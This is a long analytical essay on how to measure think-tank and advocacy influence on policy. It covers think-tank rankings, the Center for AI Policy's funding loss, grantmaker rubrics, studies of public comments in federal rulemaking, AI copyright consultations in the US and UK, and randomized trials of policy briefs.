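The best-known think tank ranking, the Global Go To Think Tank Index, relied on opinions. James McGann's Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program (TTCSP) at the University of Pennsylvania published it each year. Roodman and Clark's *Envelope, Please* (2012) describes how it worked in 2011. Some 1,500 people nominated more than 5,300 think tanks, and nearly 800 advisers on 30 panels then ranked them by region, field and categories such as "Greatest Impact on Public Policy". By the time of TTCSP's *2015 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*, the panel had more than 1,900 members, including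 both institutions and individual experts.

In principle, surveys could detect influence that leaves no public trace, since a former minister may know which group's memo changed a policy. But few panelists can know many of the thousands of organizations well. Clark and Roodman also criticized the index because nobody recorded why the panelists voted as they did, so a think tank that did badly couldn't find out what to improve. They preferred the approach of *Prospect* magazine, whose judges studied a few nominees in depth and explained their choices, although that takes much more time and covers few organizations.

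They also compared their per-dollar scores with the Pennsylvania ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, was 0.43 for use of the internet and social media and 0.27 for use of the news media. With so few organizations, the 0.27 could easily be chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the panelists, who may not have been thinking about value for money. Still, media mentions are among the easiest things to check, and if expert opinion matches them so poorly, there is little reason to trust it on influence, which is harder to observe.

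On Think Tanks' *This year, instead of ranking think tanks lets think about them more* criticized the Pennsylvania ranking for confusing visibility with influence on the substance of policy. Both kinds of ranking can also change how think tanks behave, as Goodhart's law would predict. Heritage Foundation founder Ed Feulner, quoted in *Heritage Mourns the Loss of James McGann* (2021), praised the Pennsylvania rankings for creating friendly competition as think tanks tried to move up. Clark and Roodman worried that the quickest way to move up was to campaign for votes. The Cato Institute used Clark and Roodman's own index for publicity, announcing in *Cato Tops New U.S. Think Tanks Rankings* that it had placed first per dollar.

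### Citations in policy documents

A citation in a government white paper is closer to a decision than a newspaper mention. Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, makes such citations searchable. Penn Libraries' *Analyze Public Policy Impact* describes Overton's database as the largest of its kind, with over 20 million works from more than 45,000 organizations.

The number of citations depends heavily on what counts as a policy document. Overton includes white papers, draft bills and parliamentary transcripts, but also briefs by think tanks and other non-governmental organizations. A group's count can therefore rise because another think tank cited it, even if no official read either paper. Think tanks also cite themselves. Overton's *Spotlight on think tanks* corrected its UK ranking after publication because the first version counted self-citations, and removing them changed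 the top ten.

Even Overton describes policy citations as one narrow measure of how people use evidence. It warns that a think tank with more citations doesn't necessarily have more influence, since one group may want a single government document to adopt its recommendation in full while another prefers many small mentions. It adds that think tanks in more closed fields, such as defence, may be underrepresented. Advice on military AI and advice to AI companies probably have the same problem.

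Some organizations also search for their name in the full text of policy documents, because officials don't always cite a specific paper. Staff at United Nations University did this for one of its institutes and found mentions that a citation search would have missed, but they treat a mention as weaker evidence than a formal citation. Neither a mention nor a citation shows whether the official relied on the work or added it to support a decision already made. For a funder, a database of policy documents is most useful for finding cases worth investigating.

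### The Center for AI Policy

A public dispute over how much such counts matter to AI funders began in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy ran out of money. The Center was a small Washington advocacy group that lobbied Congress for binding AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new federal office block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. As a 501(c)(4) non-profit, the Center could lobby freely for particular laws and endorse candidates, but donors' gifts weren't tax-deductible.

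In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, appealed for donations and listed what the group had done since its launch in June 2023. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events, appeared in 46 mainstream media pieces, published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers, and made 13 administrative filings. It never had more than ten full-time employees.

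Unlike many annual reports, the appeal separated these outputs from outcomes. According to Green-Lowe, three congressional offices had accepted the group's edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power or to keep safety officials financially independent. None of the bills passed. Three offices quoted the group in press releases about bills it had endorsed. Representative Tom Kean, whom the group had endorsed, wrote to AI companies about their security commitments in language that resembled the group's questionnaire for candidates.

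The accepted edits are the best evidence on the list. They come to about one bill for every 135 meetings, although many of the meetings had other purposes. Outsiders can't check the edits because Green-Lowe would not name the offices, saying this would seriously breach Washington norms. But a funder could have requested an introduction to the staffers and asked them in confidence whether they would have made the same changes anyway.

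In the appeal, Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, but argued that the Center's case was different because senior staff, such as legislative directors and committee counsels, met the group repeatedly and asked for its advice. Green-Lowe took this as a sign that the same people would call again if a disaster made Congress want to act on AI. That would be a real effect, but nobody could observe it when the funders had to decide, because no such disaster had happened.

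The group raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and others turned it down, and its funding fell by more than half. It was spending about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. By June it had stopped operating, though it kept its website and still existed as a legal entity.

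The output counts can't explain this change, because the Center had held more meetings and published more papers by 2025 than in 2024, when donors were eager to support it.

### Why funders refused

Green-Lowe later published several of the replies, after giving the five largest institutional funders a chance to correct factual errors. The most detailed reply came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It praised the Center's policy thinking and its work to educate policymakers, but concluded that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear the "especially high bar" Open Philanthropy sets for 501(c)(4) organizations because money for them is scarce. It also doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough.

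Longview, which advises large donors, wrote that the Center was doing good work but that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, had sent a standard rejection in March 2024. A year later, one of its managers told Green-Lowe of a concern that the group blurred ordinary AI failures with the risk of human extinction.

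The Survival and Flourishing Fund shared anonymous comments from its recommenders, who advise it on grants. Some thought other groups had done more to bring about policy changes that would not have happened otherwise, but they didn't name the changes. One admitted to mainly deferring to "what DC people told me".

At least two of these funders were asking what would have happened without the group, which is the strict test of influence, and they couldn't learn that from the meeting count. It is much harder to say whether they answered the question well, because outsiders can't see which changes they credited to other groups or how they estimated what Congress would have done anyway. The recommender who relied on people in Washington was using a reputation ranking with a very small panel. Teles and Schmitt value such opinions but admit that they can be biased, and people in Washington may also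 share the same few sources.

### The argument over scoring rubrics

Green-Lowe argued that funders should publish rubrics that list criteria and the points an applicant can earn for each. Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. In those competitions, a rehousing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored what couldn't be measured in numbers, and the organizers published the results.

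A rubric would make funders decide in advance what they value and make it harder to favor work just because it is familiar. Green-Lowe thinks this matters in AI safety because, by Green-Lowe's count, grantmaking teams have about four researchers for every political advocate. A rubric would also help applicants. If the Center had known in 2023 how many bills it was supposed to change for $2 million, it might have planned differently or turned the money down. A funder could still overrule the score but would have to explain why in writing.

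One grantmaker defended the lack of explicit targets by arguing that grantees would game them. For example, a group scored on its number of congressional meetings could schedule hundreds of low-quality ones with less relevant staffers. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding criteria until the total reasonably approximated what it wanted. Knowing the criteria can lead to the intended behavior, as when restaurants wash their dishes because they know food inspectors will check. Green-Lowe also argued that gaming a five-page rubric usually isn't worth the trouble for a million-dollar grant.

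The restaurant comparison shows why rubrics work better for some kinds of grants than for others. An inspector can see whether the dishes are clean, which does make food safer, but a funder can't see whether a meeting changed a staffer's mind. Someone has to judge the meeting's quality, and the grantee knows far more about it than the funder does. Adding criteria helps only if the new ones measure influence more directly than the old ones. Some of Green-Lowe's suggestions, such as counting meetings, papers or videos per dollar, would bring back the problem the grantmaker described.

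But the grantmaker's objection is only to rewarding counts, and a rubric can reward other things. It could give points when an official confirms that a clause came from the grantee, or when there is evidence that the official had not already planned to include it. Both would be much harder to fake than a meeting. Applicants would also learn what kind of evidence the funder wants, which the Center couldn't learn from Open Philanthropy's letter.

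Green-Lowe lost the funding in question and so is not a neutral observer. A rubric might have led to the same refusal, since the Center could show only three sets of edits to bills that failed. Written reasons would be useful whether or not the refusal was wrong, because without them neither the funder nor anyone else can later identify mistakes in the judgment.

### What AI funders publish about their decisions

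AI funders publish some of their methods. The table shows what each had disclosed by mid-2025 and what the Center for AI Policy received when it applied.

| Funder | Stated method | Reply to the Center |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Six considerations, weighed as a whole | A letter with reasons but no scores |
| Longview Philanthropy | A list of questions; numerical predictions for the grants it recommends | An email without specific criticisms |
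| Long-Term Future Fund | Reviewers score each application from −5 to +5 | A standard rejection |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders comment anonymously and answer one round of questions | Comments without numbers |

Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants: the applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgment and awareness of risks, the cost-effectiveness of the budget, and whether the size of the grant suited the program. Only the track record directly concerns past results, and the list doesn't define success for an advocacy group. A group with 406 meetings and a group with one amended law could both claim a good record. Green-Lowe could match the refusal letter to at most three of the six considerations.

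The Long-Term Future Fund has a more explicit procedure. One person investigates and scores each application, other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. The threshold varied between 2.0 and 2.5 before rising to 2.9. Scoring lets the fund compare very different projects and raise its standard when money is short. But each reviewer gives a single number, so an applicant with a 2.5 can't tell whether the reviewers doubted its influence, its staff or the importance of its goal. One manager told Green-Lowe that the fund deliberately includes people with different principles and has no universal criteria.

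Another manager at the fund had suggested measuring every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, through research or lobbying, would score 100. The manager later decided that correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses. Green-Lowe thought even a rough estimate would be better than none, because it might show which of two grants was ten times as valuable. For advocacy, though, the estimate is the product of several guesses: whether the group changes a law, whether the law changes what companies do, and whether that prevents a disaster. A funder could estimate the group's effect on the law without estimating the other two effects.

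Longview's practice of making predictions is the most promising of these for measuring influence. When it recommends a grant, it tells donors which key outcomes it expects and how likely they are. After enough grants, donors can check whether outcomes that Longview called 30 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time. But a correct prediction that a bill will pass doesn't show that the grantee helped to pass it. To estimate the grantee's effect, Longview would have to predict the bill's chances both with and without the grant. It is also unclear whether Longview makes predictions for applicants it rejects. If it doesn't, nobody can learn from the good grants it missed.

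An independent evaluator could check such judgments, but AI policy groups rarely seem to get one. The study of ControlAI's parliamentary work by lgonza comes close, but its authors were not fully independent of ControlAI. Cost doesn't seem to be a good excuse. Green-Lowe estimated that a donor could hire a professional analyst to write criteria and run one round of grants in about three months for roughly $50,000, or about 3 percent of the $1.6 million a year that the Center for AI Policy needed to keep its team.

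## Observational studies: do submissions change rules?

Funders had trouble judging the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings partly because no public record showed officials' plans before each one. US federal rulemaking leaves such a record in the docket. Researchers can compare the proposed rule with the final one, read the comments that anyone may submit in between, and see in the final rule's preamble how the agency answered the significant ones.

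The docket shows what changed but often not why. An agency that extends a deadline after forty companies complained may have been responding to the companies, the White House, a judge or its own engineers. The studies in this section are observational, so researchers analyzed comments people chose to send and had no control group of rules that received none. They can show that comments and changes go together, but rarely what an agency would have done without the comments.

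### How researchers link a comment to a change

The oldest method is hand coding. A researcher reads a comment, notes what it asks for, and compares the proposed and final rules to see whether the agency did it. In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord used a five-point scale from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the commenter got most of what it wanted). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted a 2015 rule on protected waters to keep its protection for tributaries and to go further in several places. The final rule kept that protection and added some for prairie potholes, but left exemptions for ditches as they were. Judge-Lord scored this 1. The score measures preference attainment, so it includes changes the agency would have made anyway.

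Hand coding is slow, and Judge-Lord's research assistants covered only a few dozen rules. Software can cover thousands by searching for phrases that appear in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal. This method misses ideas that an agency adopted but reworded. *Tracing Influence at Scale* (Xing, Hackinen and Carenini, 2023) calls word overlap a noisy measure of influence at best.

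Language models can match texts by meaning instead. Xing and colleagues trained a small model to match comments with the agency responses that address them. On 160 pairs that law students had scored for relevance, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the students', compared with 0.82 for GPT-4, then the strongest model available. But a match shows only that the agency addressed the point, possibly by rejecting it.

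The largest project of this kind is the *DOCKET* dataset (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, November 2026), which holds 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. Language models split the comments into 13.6 million claims, such as "this deadline is too short", and matched them to individual provisions in the proposed and final rules.

To check the matching, Spangher and colleagues used a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had cited individual comments by number. Their system found 88 percent of about 1,200 known links. The result depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. At first, the model that judged the matches agreed with the known links only 67 percent of the time, because it didn't count a response as addressing a comment if the agency disagreed with that comment. After they corrected the instructions, agreement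 rose to 96 percent.

Accuracy also varies by agency. One of the models that filter possible matches did very badly on comments to the Food and Drug Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, where the researchers had few confirmed matches to test it on. Those agencies regulate medical devices and cars, so anyone using DOCKET to study AI rules should check the matches by hand.

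### Business comments and mass campaigns

The best-known hand-coded study is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This pattern would appear if business comments were influential, but also if agencies and businesses had reached the same view separately, or if businesses had persuaded the agencies in other ways and then repeated their arguments in writing.

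Later work has not consistently found the same advantage. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organizations co-signed on nearly 350 rules. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but not from business-dominated ones. Judge-Lord found no relationship between business-led coalitions and success, although that sample included unusually many controversial rules.

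In Judge-Lord's data, the strongest predictor of success was whether a coalition supported the proposal. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents on the five-point scale, partly because many proposals become final with little change. A think tank that endorses every proposal it likes will therefore seem successful even if no official reads its comments. A funder should give more weight to changes the agency did not propose.

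Many advocacy groups also count the comments they persuade other people to send. According to *Public Pressure*, a companion chapter by Judge-Lord, 100 organizations mobilized over 80 percent of public comments. Steven Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 of these mass campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. The agency was more likely to refer to the detailed comments that groups wrote themselves than to the form letters they organized. Several kinds of changes to the rules, such as changes in how many companies they covered and when they took effect, also matched the detailed comments better.

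Judge-Lord objects to this comparison because the same groups often send both. The Sierra Club's lawyers submit a technical analysis while its digital team collects signatures to give the analysis more political weight. So Judge-Lord compared whole coalitions with and without mass campaigns. Among public-interest coalitions, those with a campaign did about one point worse. Among business and other private coalitions, the estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

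Campaigns may score lower because groups save them for fights they expect to lose, or run them mainly to recruit members, so the lower scores don't show that campaigns backfire. But they give little support to the idea that more letters produce better results. The coalition behind the 2015 water rule mobilized 943,931 comments and scored 1, the same as a coalition of three environmental groups that ran no mass campaign in an air quality rulemaking a few years earlier.

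Judge-Lord also concludes that coalitions do better when they bring in more members of Congress, but the chapter's regression doesn't support this. Each additional legislator is associated with a gain of 0.008 points, with a standard error about three times as large.

Mass comments may still matter in particular cases. Thousands of people wrote in support of the Federal Trade Commission's proposed "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing. Officials later told Judge-Lord that the response had scared off members of Congress whom the industry expected to block the rule. Their firsthand account is plausible, and a comparison of draft and final texts would miss this effect, because without the letters the rule might not have survived.

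### Which parts of a rule change

A long rule can contain hundreds of separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) therefore matched comments with 12,243 individual obligations in EPA proposals. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest.

This difference may not reflect influence, because it became smaller and statistically inconclusive in comparisons of obligations within the same rule. Some proposals may both attract many comments and undergo heavy revision for another reason, such as being controversial or having a weak first draft. Obligations that drew opposition were about as likely to change as those that drew support, which is hard to reconcile with agencies counting comments for and against.

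Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter in the data had addressed. So agencies change a great deal without being asked, and a group that asks for many changes will get some of them by chance. If a group objects to ten obligations that hardly anyone else mentions, EPA will probably revise about five, though not necessarily in the direction the group wanted. The group could then truthfully report that EPA had revised half the provisions it commented on, even if its comment had made no difference.

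### Why two large studies seem to disagree

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether agencies act on comments. The first, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as finding that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

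An advocacy group that reports "the agency cited our comment" has shown that officials read it, or at least a summary of it. The agency may have cited the comment to explain why the group was wrong.

Spangher and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that comments substantially affect rules. They took 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a matching provision in a final rule that the agency had either modified or added since the proposal. A language model then judged what the agency had done with the comment:

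| What the agency did | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Used the comment's wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Addressed the concern in its own words | 11.8% | 32% |
| Rejected the suggestion, or only covered the same topic | 77.4% | 42% |

The studies appear to conflict mainly because they begin with different sets of comments. Love starts with the comments an agency cited, whether or not the agency changed anything. Spangher and colleagues sampled only comments that matched a provision the agency had already changed or added. That sample can't show how often comments succeed, because it excludes those that matched no such provision.

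Modified provisions are also rare. In the dockets where DOCKET has both a proposal and a final rule, agencies modified about 12,500 of roughly 163,000 proposed provisions, or less than 8 percent. The 10.8 percent in the table therefore covers only comments on a small and unusual part of what agencies propose. It is also a percentage of comments, although Spangher and colleagues' summary could be read to mean that agencies took wording from commenters in 11 to 26 percent of the provisions they rewrote. If a provision drew fifty comments, the agency could use wording from one and none from the other forty-nine.

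The rate at which agencies adopt commenters' wording depends heavily on whether it is measured against linked claims or all claims. DOCKET contains 494,487 links between a claim in a comment and a provision in a final rule. If agencies used the commenter's wording in 13.8 percent of these links, the sample average, that would be roughly 68,000 cases, or about one for every 200 claims in the comments. The true share could be higher, because the system misses some links and hasn't yet matched comments submitted to agencies with their own comment systems, such as the FCC.

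The studies nearly agree where they measure something similar. In DOCKET, agencies accepted 25 percent of the comments they responded to and partly accepted 11 percent, so they did not agree, even in part, with about two-thirds. That is close to Love's figure, although an agency can agree with a comment without changing the rule, and the match may be partly a coincidence.

### Why shared wording is not proof

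Even when a commenter's exact words appear in a final rule, the commenter may not have put them there. One of the strongest examples of uptake that Spangher and colleagues list from their sample concerns a Federal Aviation Administration proposal to restrict an area of airspace. A commenter wrote that the area would be active less than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be enough. The final rule limited the area's use to 36 days a year.

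The wording matches, but the commenter was describing how the area would be used, not proposing a limit. The figure probably came from the government's own plans. Officials may have written it into the rule because of this comment, or because someone else wanted a firm limit. The commenter apparently wanted no permanent restricted area, and the comment did not achieve that.

Commenters and officials also draw on the same statute, court decisions and technical standards. If an agency's proposal asks whether one year would be a reasonable transition period, dozens of commenters will write "one year". A group may also have learned in a private meeting what the agency was planning and then recommended it. Several organizations often ask for the same change, and the text doesn't show which of them influenced the agency.

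Human checking only partly helps. A reviewer examined 51 cases of apparent uptake and agreed in 80 percent that the wording came from the comment. The reviewer also found shared language in most of the 19 comparison cases, which the model had put in other categories. Spangher and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't exaggerate uptake. It could also mean that overlap is so common in this kind of writing that it is weak evidence of influence.

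Textual overlap is also a poor guide to whether a change is important. Fan and Yao found that a measure of textual similarity could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. "Within 30 days" and "within 90 days" are almost identical as text, but very different for a company that has to report an accident.

Looking for shared wording can also miss influence completely. If a think tank persuades an agency to drop a provision, there is no new text to compare with its submission. Agencies dropped about 70,000 proposed provisions in DOCKET, and the uptake rates cover none of them.

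A grantee's claim of uptake is still worth checking, and a funder can do some of the checking in an afternoon. It can search the agency's earlier notices for the same wording, see whether other commenters made the request first, and read the preamble for the agency's stated reason. A distinctive sentence that appears nowhere before the grantee's comment is good evidence of uptake, unlike a round number or a standard legal phrase.

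### How much of a proposal survives

These judgments depend heavily on the share of provisions that change without help from any one group, but researchers disagree about how large that share is. In DOCKET, 57 percent of proposed provisions survive into the final rule. Leahey puts the figure at 32 percent in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*.

| | Spangher and colleagues | Leahey |
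|---|---|---|
| Sample | 6,954 dockets | 954 pairs of proposed and final rules |
| Share that survived | 57% | 32% |
| Modified | 12,466 | about 2,050 |
| Dropped | 70,279 | about 13,700 |
| New in the final rule | 71,857 | about 6,700 |

Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Leahey's software breaks each obligation into an actor, a verb such as "must", an action and an object, then searches for the same structure in the final rule. If an agency rewrites a sentence thoroughly but keeps its meaning, the software counts the old obligation as removed and may count the new one as an addition. Spangher and colleagues used language models that can recognize the same requirement in different words. They also analyzed many more rules, and survival varies a lot between agencies, from about 57 percent at the Treasury to 19 percent at the Interior Department in Leahey's data.

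Leahey acknowledges that a provision's substance may survive a change in wording, but argues that new wording can have its own legal consequences. The higher survival rate is probably more useful to a funder measuring influence, because a group that asked an agency to abandon a requirement hasn't succeeded if the agency merely rephrased it.

In both datasets, agencies drop provisions about six times as often as they modify them. A group that opposes a provision therefore has a good chance of seeing it dropped whatever the group does. The chance is 43 percent for an average provision by Spangher and colleagues' count, and about two-thirds by Leahey's. A researcher using preference attainment could easily mistake this for a high success rate, and would get a different rate from each dataset.

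### Comments on AI policy

These methods are hard to apply to AI because few AI rules have been finished. Tran and colleagues collected 40 federal dockets on AI from 10 agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information, to find out who supplies regulators with evidence. They could not test influence because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Requests for information also contain no draft text, so researchers can't compare versions from before and after the comments.

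Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

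A group could use such figures to show that its submissions are better researched than a company's. This might matter, since 115 former EPA regulators said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But these figures still measure output, and companies may cite less because they rely on their own experience or have other ways to reach officials.

Some organizations mostly cite themselves. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

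Tran and colleagues excluded more than 10,000 submissions shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. The cutoff makes sense for a study of evidence, but it leaves out most of the people who commented. They illustrate their search for duplicates with two almost identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. Both objected to special copyright exceptions that OpenAI and Google had requested.

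### Copyright in the US and the UK

In February 2025, in the largest US consultation on AI, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, should contain. It received 10,068 responses. More than 9,000 came from individuals, and nearly all of those raised copyright, typically objecting to companies training AI on creative work without permission or payment. The plan, published that July, didn't address copyright.

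If volume measured influence, copyright would have featured prominently. The letters seem to have failed, and President Trump's speech at the launch supports that conclusion. He said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from.

The artists may still have had some influence. OpenAI and Google had asked the government to back their right to train on copyrighted material, and the plan didn't do that either. Officials may have intended to include such a passage and dropped it because of the letters, which would be an example of the counteractive lobbying that Dür describes. Or they may have preferred to leave the question to the courts, which were already hearing several cases. An outsider can't tell these explanations apart without earlier drafts or testimony from someone who worked on the plan.

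The British government ran a similar consultation from December 2024 to February 2025 and received about 11,500 responses. Unlike the White House, it had announced its preferred option, which was to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 3 percent supported that option and 88 percent wanted developers to get a license in every case.

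The government did not go ahead with its plan. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, left copyright unchanged but required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment. In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Respondents stopped a change that most of them opposed, but the government did not adopt the licensing rule that most of them wanted.

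This is better evidence of influence than anything in the American case, because the government stated its position before the consultation and abandoned it afterward. But the responses were only one source of pressure. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to add protections for creators to the data bill, newspapers campaigned on their front pages, and musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney spoke out. Many organizations were behind both the campaign and the responses. Ministers would probably still have retreated if almost any one of the 11,500 responses had been missing.

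The two consultations drew similar numbers of responses with a similar message, but only one was followed by a clear change of position. Two cases can't show why, but one difference is that the British opponents had allies in Parliament who could delay a bill the government wanted, while the White House could publish its plan without a vote.

### Comments written by AI

Language models have made consultation responses as easy to produce as policy briefs. In one widely reported case, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California, was considering rules that would have moved households away from gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board rejected them 7 to 5 in June 2025. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the district had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, an AI-powered platform for advocacy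 campaigns. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the district.

Those replies are a reason to investigate, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 messages lacked the sender's consent. The vote doesn't show that the messages worked, either. Business groups and some local officials also opposed the rules, and board members may have had other reasons for their votes. Two votes the other way would have passed the rules, so even a small effect could have been decisive, but nobody has established that the messages had any effect.

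Fake and duplicate comments predate language models. The FCC received around 25 million submissions in its 2017 proceeding, most of them from organized campaigns, and investigators later found that some were automated or used other people's names. Researchers and agencies can usually group identical letters and count them as one. In DOCKET, for example, about 98,000 nearly identical comments on national monuments became a single entry. This works much less well when software rewrites every letter. Spangher and colleagues warn that their method may treat paraphrased letters as separate comments, so a count of "unique" submissions may overstate how many people wrote their own.

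They also tested how well language models can predict public comments. They gave several models 558 sets of proposed rules, asked what claims commenters would make, and compared the answers with the real comments. The models imitated the style of the comments well but did much worse on substance. Depending on the model, about 65 to 80 percent of their stylistic habits also appeared in the real comments on the same rule, while only 18 to 30 percent of their claims matched a point that someone had made.

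The models also spread their claims across nearly every provision, while people concentrated on those that affected them. Five percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims, and GPT-5 mini hardly ever argued from experience. Most models' positions matched those of government or industry commenters most often and those of labor unions least often. Asking a model to write as a union changed its position more than its arguments, which remained mostly procedural and economic.

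The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and it was given little time to reason, so current systems would probably do better. The models also had to guess what commenters would say, whereas a real group can give a model its own data and members' stories. When Spangher and colleagues let GPT-5 draw on facts from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that matched a real one rose from 18 to 25 percent. An advocacy group could use AI to write a useful comment by supplying new facts, but asking for a hundred comments on a proposal will mostly produce points that officials could have generated themselves.

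## Field experiments: do briefs and research summaries change decisions?

A docket can show that officials used a commenter's fact, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate that by drawing lots. They take a list of officials, give a briefing to a random half, and later compare what the two halves did. Because chance alone decided who got the briefing, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how many officials planned to act anyway. So

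effect of the briefing = share of the briefed group that acted − share of the other group that acted

The share of unbriefed officials who acted is an estimate of how many briefed officials would have acted anyway, which a grantee's list of meetings can't show. Chance can still put more of the keen officials in one group, so researchers report a standard error with each estimate. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero. A trial also gives only an average effect, so it can't show which of the briefed officials acted because of the briefing.

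### Who reads a brief

Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) ran what they believed was the first randomized trial of a policy brief, reported in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) funded the Institute of Development Studies in Britain to do the study. The researchers emailed more than 75,000 people, mostly subscribers to research newsletters, and offered entry in a prize draw. Only 807 signed up, about 1 percent. Half of them had dropped out by the first questionnaire after the brief, and 233 remained after three months.

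Officials are easier to reach at an event they are already attending. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 newly elected or re-elected Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session at a convention the mayors were attending anyway, and 37.9 percent came. The researchers later emailed the others a link to the written brief, but relatively few clicked on it. When a grantee reports that it "sent its brief to 5,000 policymakers," most of them probably never opened it.

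### What reading does to beliefs

The brief in the 3ie trial summarized a review of whether farming programs, such as home gardens and more nutritious crops, improve children's nutrition. Beynon and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four documents: the brief alone, the brief with an opinion piece credited to a named expert, the brief with an opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow, or a placebo, which was an older brief on a different subject.

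The brief mainly led people without an opinion to form one. It raised the share with a view on the strength of the evidence by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the program, but did not significantly change the average rating. Among people who already had a view of the evidence on home gardens, the average rating fell only from 2.9 to 2.6 on a four-point scale. People who formed their first opinion during the study gave an average rating of 2.0, which the researchers thought the review justified. Adding an opinion piece did not significantly change beliefs.

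Participants who began with a high opinion of the evidence rated the brief more favorably than others did, even though it contradicted them, and mostly kept their views. The compliments a grantee receives from readers may therefore come from people who haven't changed their minds, like the Jamaican minister who endorsed a report but ignored its recommendations.

Most participants worked for aid organizations or charities or were academics, so their reactions are a weak guide to how politicians respond. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, on programs for young children. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study, which suggests that they wanted the information. A simple equation describes how far a study moves someone:

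new belief = old belief + k × (study's result − old belief)

The variable k is how far an official's estimate moves toward a study's result, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption). In Brazil, k averaged about 0.3, so a mayor who expected a program to raise test scores by 10 points and saw a study that found 4 would then expect about 8. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all.

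The officials also gave too little attention to the quality of the evidence. A study from Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under the assumptions Hjort and colleagues used, the officials should have given the Colombian study about eleven times the weight, but they gave it 1.8 times.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found something similar among government officials, aid staff and researchers at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and at workshops the two banks ran. Participants assigned probabilities to a program's possible effects, saw results whose size and precision Vivalt and Coville varied at random, and then assigned probabilities again. They gave little weight to how uncertain each result was and changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Compared with someone who started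 from the same beliefs and followed the rules of probability, they could end up expecting an effect almost 10 percent larger, with a range of plausible effects 31 percent narrower.

Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the mayors they studied, though their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise. These mayors also seem more open to evidence than officials elsewhere. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are very reluctant to change their beliefs and look for reasons to justify their earlier choices.

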